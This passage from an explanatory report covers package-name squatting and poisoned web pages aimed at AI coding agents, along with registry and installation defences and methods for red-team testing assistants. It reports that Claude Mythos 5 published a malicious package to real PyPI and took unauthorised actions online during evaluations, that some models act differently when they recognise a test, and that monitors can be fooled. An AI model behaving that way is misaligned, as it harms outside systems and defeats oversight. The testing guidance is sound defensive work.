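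Park recommends checking several registries, including mirrors, because an attacker may have registered a name on PyPI. However, a mirror will usually give the same result as PyPI.

### Separating documents from instructions

An agent can also treat the text it reads as information and follow instructions only from its user. If a README contains an instruction to send a file somewhere or install an unrelated tool, the agent has no reason to follow it. Defences against prompt injection usually aim for this, and it would also help against hidden text written to make an assistant favour a product.

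Keeping documents and instructions apart is harder during installation. A user who asks an agent to set up a project wants it to follow the README, including the install commands. A command written in good faith that names an unregistered package looks the same as any other command, so the agent needs a further rule that a document may propose a package, but the agent must check who owns it before installing it. Without that check, keeping documents and instructions apart would not have stopped the installations in the llms.txt study.

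### What registries block now

According to Churilov, anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. Aikido reports that npm does reject names too similar to existing ones, though this rule catches misspellings better than invented names. npm also keeps placeholder packages under some names as a security measure, and PyPI has a list of prohibited names. Outsiders could still register 41 of the invented names that Churilov disclosed to PyPI.

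Churilov found that people had registered about 1% of the invented names within six months. At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed. In one case, somebody published malware under a name after a model had invented it. That case is stronger evidence of criminal slopsquatting than the Clerk package, because there is a record of the model producing the name before anyone registered it. The timing alone doesn't prove that the attacker got the name from a model.

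Skill marketplaces are newer, and ClawHub's rules did not stop Spira and colleagues from publishing copies of existing skills under the names that assistants wrongly chose. The researchers suggest that platforms let only one account use each project name. That would be very disruptive on GitHub, where a developer's own copy of a project normally keeps the original's name. They also suggest that platforms register likely wrong names themselves and redirect users to the real project, which would affect far fewer people.

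### Reserving names and using failed lookups

A registry can use its own records to find package names worth blocking. When somebody tries to install a package that doesn't exist, the registry logs a failed lookup. Many failed lookups for one name suggest that people or agents already think the package exists, whether a model invented the name or it came from an error in a document. The word "slopsquatting" came out of a conversation about these logs.

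The logs are dangerous for the same reason, since an attacker could use them as a list of targets. They can also contain the names of companies' internal packages, which installers sometimes look for in public registries by mistake. A registry should therefore use the logs privately and publish at most the names it blocks as a result.

Secrecy may matter less for a list of names that models invent. Churilov's list was public by accident for six months, and people registered the published names at about the same rate as unpublished ones. The data rule out an increase in the registration rate of more than 2.5 percentage points, though an attacker who registered a single well-chosen name could still do a lot of damage.

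A package name may be taken even if looking it up fails. In a forum discussion of *PEP 752*, a proposal for namespaces in package repositories, one participant described a name that returned a "not found" error on PyPI but that somebody had apparently reserved. A registry could reserve dangerous names the same way, without publishing anything under them.

Volunteers have tried to block attackers by registering package names first. In *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, a developer said that he and a friend had done this with a group of names likely to attract attackers. Others objected that this broke PyPI's rules and let two private individuals decide whether an honest project could use one of the names. One participant, who had tried something similar, advised asking PyPI's administrators to prohibit the names.

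Namespaces and verified publishers offer broader protection than a list of individual names, because a reserved prefix also covers names that no model has made up yet. This helps when a model applies a company's naming convention to a package that never existed. It doesn't help with names outside the prefix, and attackers can still take over a verified publisher's account.

### Checks at installation

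A check at installation is the last chance to prevent harm, and it works whether the package name came from a model, a document or a colleague. The common measures do quite different things.

**Approved lists.** A company can restrict its developers and agents to installing packages from a list of reviewed ones. A newly registered package isn't on the list, so its installation fails. Spracklen and colleagues call curated lists "blunt and reactive", because someone has to keep updating them, and developers who wait too long for approval may try to bypass them. The company also has to configure its installers to look for internal packages only in its own registry. As Churilov notes, Alex Birsan showed in 2021 that an installer could silently replace an internal package with a public one of the same name.

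An install gate automatically checks each package and blocks it, allows it or sends it to a person for review. A gate that checks only whether the package name exists will allow every package an attacker has published. A useful gate also checks the package's age, its publisher, known malware reports and whether the official project links to it. This takes less work than having a person review every package, but it will miss malicious packages that show none of these warning signs.

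An installer can enforce a **minimum age** by refusing anything published within, say, the past seven days, which gives security companies time to find malware. If they find and remove a malicious package on the third day, nobody who follows the rule can install it, but if they take 60 days, the rule protects people for only the first seven. Lanyado's harmless `huggingface-cli` package was available for three months, so a seven-day wait would have prevented only about 8% of its downloads, assuming a steady rate.

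A minimum-age rule can apply to the package or to each release. If it applies only to the package, an attacker who takes over a ten-year-old package can publish a malicious release that passes immediately. Applying the rule to each release catches this, because the malicious release is new, but it also delays security fixes. If criminals are already exploiting a flaw, a seven-day wait leaves users exposed for another week. Companies therefore need a way to let urgent fixes through, and a person should confirm each one against the project's own security notice, since an attacker can call any release urgent.

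**Lockfiles.** A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a digital fingerprint of its contents. Later installations must match it, so they can't silently switch to a malicious new release. But a lockfile doesn't check whether the original package was safe. If an agent installs an attacker's package and then writes the lockfile, every colleague who installs from it will get the same malicious code.

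A sandbox is an isolated environment where code can run without reaching the rest of the computer. Park recommends using a fresh one for every run, letting it contact only approved addresses and recording what happens inside. This limits what the code can steal or damage, but doesn't prevent a bad installation. The protection ends if the developer gives the sandbox real access keys or later moves the package into a live product.

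Approved lists offer the surest protection against a newly registered package name. A minimum age requirement protects against it until the package reaches that age, and a gate protects against it if it checks more than whether the package exists. A lockfile only preserves an earlier decision, good or bad.

### Who should be responsible

People disagree about which of these parties should do the work.

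There is a strong case that model makers should be responsible for preventing bad recommendations, because the invented names come from their products and one improvement to a model protects everyone who uses it. But they can't know who will own a name next month, and they don't control what other companies' documentation says.

Only a registry can stop every attacker from registering a package name, whichever assistant or document mentions it. Many Python developers would still object to making this the registry's responsibility. "LLMs hallucinating package names is not PyPi's responsibility", one participant wrote in the forum thread, and blamed people who let AI write their code. Blocking a name also prevents honest developers from using it.

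The owner of a faulty document is in the best position to correct it, since its readers can't. Before publishing instructions, a software company can check every package name and domain in them, then register or remove any that nobody owns. This costs little, but it doesn't help with names that models invent without reading any document.

Employers can require every developer and agent to use the same installation check, and they bear much of the loss when something goes wrong. Students, hobbyists and very small firms have nobody to run such a check for them.

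The case for holding users responsible is that they decide to run the code. In the forum thread, the developer who had registered the names argued that large companies are spending millions to persuade less technical people to adopt risky habits, so the community should protect those people as well as teach them. Another participant replied that the responsible course was to tell newcomers not to run untrusted code, and added, "do not assume PyPi is safe". The argument for user responsibility is reasonable when a professional has turned off an agent's approval prompts, but much weaker when a beginner can't tell who owns a package or when the agent installs the package before the user sees its name.

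Responsibility for each error should go to whoever can prevent it most easily. Documentation owners should fix wrong commands, registries should block package names that several models keep inventing, and agent makers should not let agents install unfamiliar packages without a check. Many companies told Spira and colleagues that the problem lay elsewhere, so employers can't rely on any of this yet and need their own controls at installation.

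### Which defence stops which attack

| Defence | Attacker registers an invented name | Trusted package gets a malicious release | Planted text promotes a malicious package | Agent picks the wrong repository or skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or model editing | Makes it less likely to work | No | No | Untested |
| Output limited to listed names | Only if the list leaves the name out | No | Only if the list leaves the package out | No |
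| Search before fetching | Sometimes | No | No, and may find the planted text | Often |
| Names reserved by the platform | If reserved in time | No | No | If reserved in time |
| Approved list | Yes | Only if it approves individual versions | Yes | Only if it covers repositories and skills |
| Minimum age for releases | During the wait | During the wait | Only if the release is new | Only if the rule covers them |
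| Lockfile | Only after a correct first install | Until the next update | Only after a correct first install | No |
| Sandbox | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

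## Testing whether an assistant recommends safely

A defence that worked in a study may fail in a product with a different model, search tool, settings or users. An operator can test a defence in their own product by giving the assistant tasks that contain deliberately bad material and recording what it recommends and does.

### The user, the attacker and the harm

Before running any tests, the tester should write down who is using the assistant, what the attacker can do and which outcome counts as harm. In the PDF example, the user might be a developer who lets a coding agent run commands without approval. The attacker might be able to publish one web page and one package but not edit a library's official documentation. The harm would be that the agent runs the install command for the attacker's package.

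Published tests differ widely in how much they let the attacker do. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) allows one bad page among an assistant's search results. Bagmar and Saraf let the attacker edit a project's setup files and run a package server. A product could pass one of these tests and fail the other.

The definition of harm also has to cover timing. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests of wrong package names, agents ran the attacker's install command 91 times and flagged the problem afterwards in 68 of them. Bagmar and Saraf count all 91 as failures, because a malicious package could have run its code before the warning appeared. A tester who accepted any warning as a success would have reported only 23 failures.

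### Clean and poisoned versions of each task

Each task needs two versions that are identical except that one includes the bad material. In the clean version of the PDF task, the search results describe suitable libraries. The poisoned version adds a page recommending a harmless test package that stands in for malware. If the agent picks the test package only when that page is present, the page probably caused the failure.

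Dong and colleagues used language models to write 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks, including prompt injection, misinformation and hidden advertising. Each case has an ordinary question and a fake page, which the researchers added to five real search results. They kept a case only if a small model, Qwen3-8B, gave the harmful answer with the fake page and a harmless one without it.

This filter removes attacks that could never work and would make every assistant look safe. But every remaining attack has already worked on one model, so the failure rates are probably higher than they would be for a random selection of fake pages.

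*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* proposes testing coding agents on two versions of a project that are identical except that one already contains a suitable package. The agent should reuse the package in that version and may need to add one in the other. An agent that always adds packages, or never does, would fail one version in each pair.

### Keeping tests away from public registries

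Tests with malicious packages should run in a closed environment with a private copy of the registry, so that the packages don't reach outside systems. During a 2026 cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the real PyPI, and 15 outside systems installed it. The evaluation was meant to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected. Anthropic at first said that Claude apparently believed it was in a simulation, but later concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that justified continuing.

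The prompt included a statement that Claude had no internet access, but that statement could not block a connection. A tester should block outgoing traffic in a way the agent can't change, then confirm from inside the environment that the real registry is unreachable. Sophos advises assuming that an agent can reach the whole internet until the containment is shown to prevent it. Live monitoring is also important, since Anthropic identified this incident and two others in a later review of 141,006 evaluation runs.

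Deliberately giving a model internet access during a test is also risky. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 was given such access and took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

Testing without any network access can make installations fail. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) ran every trial in a fresh, isolated container with networking turned off. The install command failed in 1,214 of the 1,779 trials in which an assistant ran one, almost always because it couldn't download other packages that the project needed. Shan could still measure whether the assistant tried to install the software. A private registry that holds the necessary packages would also let the tester see what happens after a successful installation.

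Closed tests also protect people who never agreed to take part. Bagmar and Saraf served their test package from their own machine and registered nothing on PyPI. The package recorded the names but not the values of the machine's environment variables, which often hold access keys. Dong and colleagues themselves added fake pages to the search results, because manipulating a real search engine could have harmed its other users.

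Lanyado, Eriksen and the Pandex researchers published harmless packages on public registries. Their experiments could show whether strangers would install them, which a closed test can't. But those strangers hadn't consented, and Pandex's code ran on other companies' computers. Someone testing their own assistant doesn't need that evidence, so they have little reason to take the risk. They can publish the rates and kinds of failure without listing names that an attacker could register.

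### The product and the bare model

The tester should run the same tasks on the model alone and on the whole product, including its search tool, saved memory, permissions and installation checks. Comparing the results shows whether the rest of the product makes the model safer or less safe.

Dong and colleagues tested the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, in three search assistant designs. The table shows how often the model gave the harmful answer when a fake page was present.

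| Design | Prompt injection | Misinformation | All five risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search before answering | 88.9% | 96.7% | 90.5% |
| Model chooses whether to search, up to three times | 79.4% | 90.6% | 77.8% |
| Deep research, with several rounds of searching | 9.4% | 77.2% | 57.4% |

The model is now old, but every row uses the same one, so the differences come from the program around it. Deep research did better partly because it searched more. When the researchers had the last two designs use nine searches each, the failure rate was 36.7% for the simpler design and 46.2% for deep research.

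Products that share a model can also have different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two share an underlying model but that Fable has stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards. An operator should therefore test the version its users will get.

Approval prompts are harder to test automatically. In half of Shan's main trials, the assistant had to ask before each command, but a script granted all 4,498 requests. These trials test whether having to ask changes the assistant's behaviour. Testing whether approval prompts stop bad installations requires real people who can refuse.

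### Five measures

No single number is enough, because an assistant can do well on one measure by doing badly on another.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Harmful recommendation rate | Poisoned runs in which the assistant recommends the bad item ÷ all poisoned runs |
| Action rate | Runs in which someone or something then acts on the recommendation ÷ runs with a harmful recommendation |
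| Correct warning rate | Poisoned runs with a specific warning before any harm ÷ all poisoned runs |
| False warning rate | Clean runs with a warning ÷ all clean runs |
| Usefulness on clean tasks | Clean runs in which the user gets a suitable result ÷ all clean runs |

For an agent, choosing a package counts as recommending it, even if the agent never mentions it to the user. The last two measures detect an assistant that avoids harmful recommendations only by warning about everything and recommending nothing.

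The package hallucination rate covers only nonexistent names, so it can't replace the harmful recommendation rate. If the tasks ask for lists of packages, the utility score from Djire and colleagues can measure usefulness.

Testers should take results from records of commands and installed packages, because an assistant's own account can be incomplete. In 998 of Shan's 2,114 completed trials, the assistant ran an install command but reported that the software was not installed. Many of those reports were accurate because the command had failed, but a tester who read only the reports wouldn't have known that the assistant had tried to install the software.

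An automatic grader that reads the model's reasoning can have the same problem. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed the PyPI incident because Claude's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

### From a recommendation to an installation

Suppose a tester gives a coding agent 1,000 poisoned tasks. It recommends the bad package in 200 runs (20%) and installs it in 100 of those (50%). The overall installation rate is:

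0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, or 10%

The 20% figure measures how well defences work before the recommendation, such as search filters, training and the model's weighing of sources. The 50% figure measures how well the later defences work, including the agent's own checks, approval prompts and the install gate. The 10% figure measures how well both sets of defences work together.

If a new install gate blocked 90 of the 100 installations, the overall rate would fall to 1%. But the agent would still recommend the bad package in 20% of runs, and a user who copied the command to a computer without the gate would have no protection.

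The two rates can also affect each other. A search filter might halve the number of harmful recommendations to 100 by removing the clumsiest pages. If the remaining pages were more convincing and the agent installed the package in 80 of those runs, the overall rate would fall only to 8%, rather than the 5% that halving suggests. The tester therefore needs to measure every stage again after changing one.

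All these rates assume the bad page is present. If only one real request in 1,000 brought up such a page, a 10% installation rate would mean one bad installation in 10,000 requests. The same applies to the figures from Dong and colleagues, who say their rates measure how susceptible an assistant is, not how often it fails in use.

### How many runs are enough

A test with no failures doesn't show that failures never happen. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is:

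chance of no failures = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an assistant gives bad answers at a true rate of 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean result in 300 runs therefore rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. The true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 100 bad answers among 10,000. For other clean tests, the highest remaining rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

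| Runs without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Bad answers per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

In Shan's study, Claude Fable 5 opened no provenance information before installing in any of its 50 trials. Shan gives 7.1% as the upper limit on the true rate of opening it. There are several ways to calculate this limit, and the two-sided interval Shan used gives a higher one here than a one-sided interval would.

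Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs. At the average costs in Shan's study, those runs would cost roughly $30,000 with Claude Fable 5 ($1.00 per trial) and $430 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (1.4 cents per trial). Small operators will often have to accept a wider range or rely on an install gate whose behaviour they can check more cheaply.

The formula also requires independent runs, and repeating a task may add little information. Bagmar and Saraf ran eight of their attacks ten times on each of nine pairings of model and harness. In 56 of the 72 combinations, all ten runs had the same result. If an assistant always behaved the same way on a given task, running ten tasks 30 times each would give the tester no more information than running each once. The upper limit would then be 26%, rather than the 1% calculated from 300 independent runs. Adding tasks is usually better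 than repeating them, although some repetition is needed to measure how much the answers vary.

The tester should repeat the evaluation after every update to the model, the harness, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or the search tool. Bagmar and Saraf note that companies also change hosted models without renaming them, so regular repeats are useful even when nothing seems to have changed. Each repeat should use the same tasks and the same method of extracting and scoring answers, unlike Churilov's rerun of the 2024 package tests.

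Small changes in the failure rate between versions may be due to chance. If failures rose from 3 in 300 runs to 8 in 300, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in five even if the assistant hadn't changed. The operator could run more tasks before deciding whether to withdraw the update.

### Testing stated confidence

To test calibration, the tester asks the assistant for two probabilities for each package, that it suits the task and that it is safe, and records both before scoring the answer. The tester then groups the answers by stated confidence, as when calculating the calibration error.

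Each group needs enough answers. Suppose 90% of the recommendations that an assistant makes with 95% confidence turn out to be good.

| Recommendations with 95% confidence | Good ones | Plausible range for the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 500 | 450 | 87% to 92% |

With 50 recommendations, the assistant could still be well calibrated, because the range includes 95%. With 500, it is almost certainly overconfident.

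The mix of tasks in a test also affects how well calibrated the assistant appears. Suppose the recommendations it makes with 95% confidence are good 98% of the time on clean tasks and 70% of the time on poisoned ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, 84% would be good, and the assistant would look badly overconfident. If only 1% of real tasks were poisoned, about 97.7% would be good, and it would be slightly underconfident. The tester should therefore report results for clean and poisoned tasks separately, then combine them in the proportions expected in real use.

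### Existing tests of search and coding agents

Dong and colleagues tested 17 models as search agents, most of them in September 2025. When GPT-5 was allowed to decide when to search, it never followed a prompt injection, but it still failed on other risks. Misinformation was the most effective attack overall.

They also tested two defences. A warning in the prompt about unreliable websites barely helped. Having a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, remove suspicious pages roughly halved the failure rate, although it caught only 44.2% of the fake pages. GPT-4.1-mini could often identify a bad page when asked to look for one, but did not use this ability when answering a user.

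The test leaves out commercial search products such as ChatGPT's because the researchers needed to insert pages into the search results. The test also ends when the assistant answers, so it doesn't measure whether anyone would install a package or open a link.

Bagmar and Saraf's test covers that later step for coding agents. In 270 runs, none of their nine pairings avoided any of the package versions with known flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused one such package in all 10 runs when told to check versions for known flaws, and in 2 of 10 runs without that instruction. Instructions to check package sources had no effect on this problem in the models tested, so a tester can't assume that an assistant that checks one thing will check another.

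The agents gave no false warnings on Bagmar and Saraf's clean projects, but there were only a few. The test also covers bad names already in documents, so it provides little evidence about names that models invent.

Shan tested whether assistants look at evidence of a package's origin before installing it. The study added signatures, build records, component lists or statements of official channels to copies of six research software projects. Some signatures came from the wrong party. In 1,920 trials with three models, the assistants opened any of this evidence before installing in 9 (0.5%) and never ran a command to verify it. A smaller follow-up with three other models, including Claude Fable 5, found one case in 194 trials.

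Publishing signatures therefore did almost nothing to protect these assistants' users. But the projects weren't malicious and the user had already asked for them, so the study doesn't show how often skipping the signature check would cause harm.

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* proposes scoring an agent on whether its code works and whether it avoids unnecessary packages and package versions with known flaws. Each task would use a fixed copy of a project and a reference date, so that agents don't lose points for missing flaws discovered later. Some tasks would state the rules for choosing packages and others would omit them, to test an agent's judgement separately from its ability to follow instructions.

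The proposal has no model scores yet and doesn't include an attacker. In the real code changes it is based on, agents chose versions with known flaws for 2.46% of the dependencies they added or updated, compared with 1.64% for people. The agents and people may have been working on different tasks, so this difference doesn't prove that agents choose worse.

### What system cards report

AI companies publish safety results for new models in documents called system cards. The results most relevant to recommendations are usually those for prompt injection.

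Anthropic's 2026 cards regularly cover the problem. The June card lists tests in coding, computer use and web browsing with attackers who adapt to the defences, and a live bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding failures (Anthropic). In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5's largest improvement over Opus 4.8 in its tests of agents was in resistance to prompt injection. Anthropic said that by September, Claude Mythos 5.1 was its most resistant model so far on an outside benchmark. The Mythos 5.2 card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also has a section on prompt injection in agents.

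OpenAI likewise describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came directly through chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, which is how a poisoned web page or README reaches an assistant.

The measured success rate of an attack also depends on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface without safeguards, it succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 has since been replaced, but a single rate for a newer model could omit the same kind of variation.

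An assistant that passes every prompt-injection test may still make unsafe recommendations, because a page can falsely describe a package as the official choice without giving the model any instructions. GPT-4.1-mini with deep research, for example, failed on 9.4% of prompt injections but 77.2% of misinformation cases.

| Test | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Harmful answers when one search result is fake | Commercial search products and what users do next |
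| Bagmar and Saraf | Installation of bad packages named in setup files | Names that models invent, and a wide range of clean projects |
| Shan | Whether assistants look at provenance before installing | Malicious packages and actual harm |
| *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* | Choice of packages and versions | Attackers, and model scores so far |
| Prompt injection tests in system cards | Obedience to planted instructions | Acceptance of false claims that contain no instruction |

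An operator who wants to cover the whole path from a poisoned page to an installed package must combine parts of these tests.

### Ways a test can mislead

Because the registry changes, the test results depend on the date of the registry copy, as hallucination rates do. The tester can keep an old copy to compare versions of the assistant and use a recent one to judge current risk.

An unregistered name can also make an assistant look more careful than it is. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's Rust tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 corrected a misspelled package name only because the package didn't exist and the build failed. If an attacker had registered the name, the build could have succeeded. The private registry should therefore contain a harmless package under every bad name in the test.

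Dong and colleagues have published their test cases, so later models may train on them and could then recognise a particular fake page without getting better at spotting others. This problem also affects defences that researchers build and test on the same attacks. Bagmar and Saraf's installation check caught ten of the eleven attacks it was meant to cover, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show how it would handle new ones. Testers can keep some tasks private, write new ones regularly and give a person time to look for ways around the defences.

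A grader that accepts any name in the registry is too lenient. It would mark `tabula` as a correct answer to the PDF question, and it would accept an attacker's package once the tester had put it in the private registry. Each task needs a list of suitable packages, and a person should review answers that aren't on the list, since some may be good.

Helpfulness ratings have a similar weakness. Dong and colleagues tested models that could choose whether to search, and the answers averaged 91.4 out of 100 for helpfulness with genuine results and 92.2 when a fake page was added. The grader scored answers on how useful they seemed, not whether they were correct, so it didn't penalise the harmful ones.

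An assistant may behave differently if something in the test environment looks artificial. Bagmar and Saraf served the same bad package from a local address and from a public web address. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in GitHub's Copilot CLI, avoided the package in all ten runs with the public address and in none of the ten with the local one. A local address can look like a developer's own test server, so a closed environment that uses one may give the wrong failure rate. The tester can instead give the private registry a realistic address inside the closed network.

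In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might have been more careful on the real internet, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the rates outside the test. A model that recognises a test could also be more careful than usual, and the test would then underestimate the risk.

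OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings, and that readers should consider signs that the model knew it was being tested. Testers can report separately the runs in which an assistant mentions a test. This will miss some cases, because models don't always state what affects their behaviour.
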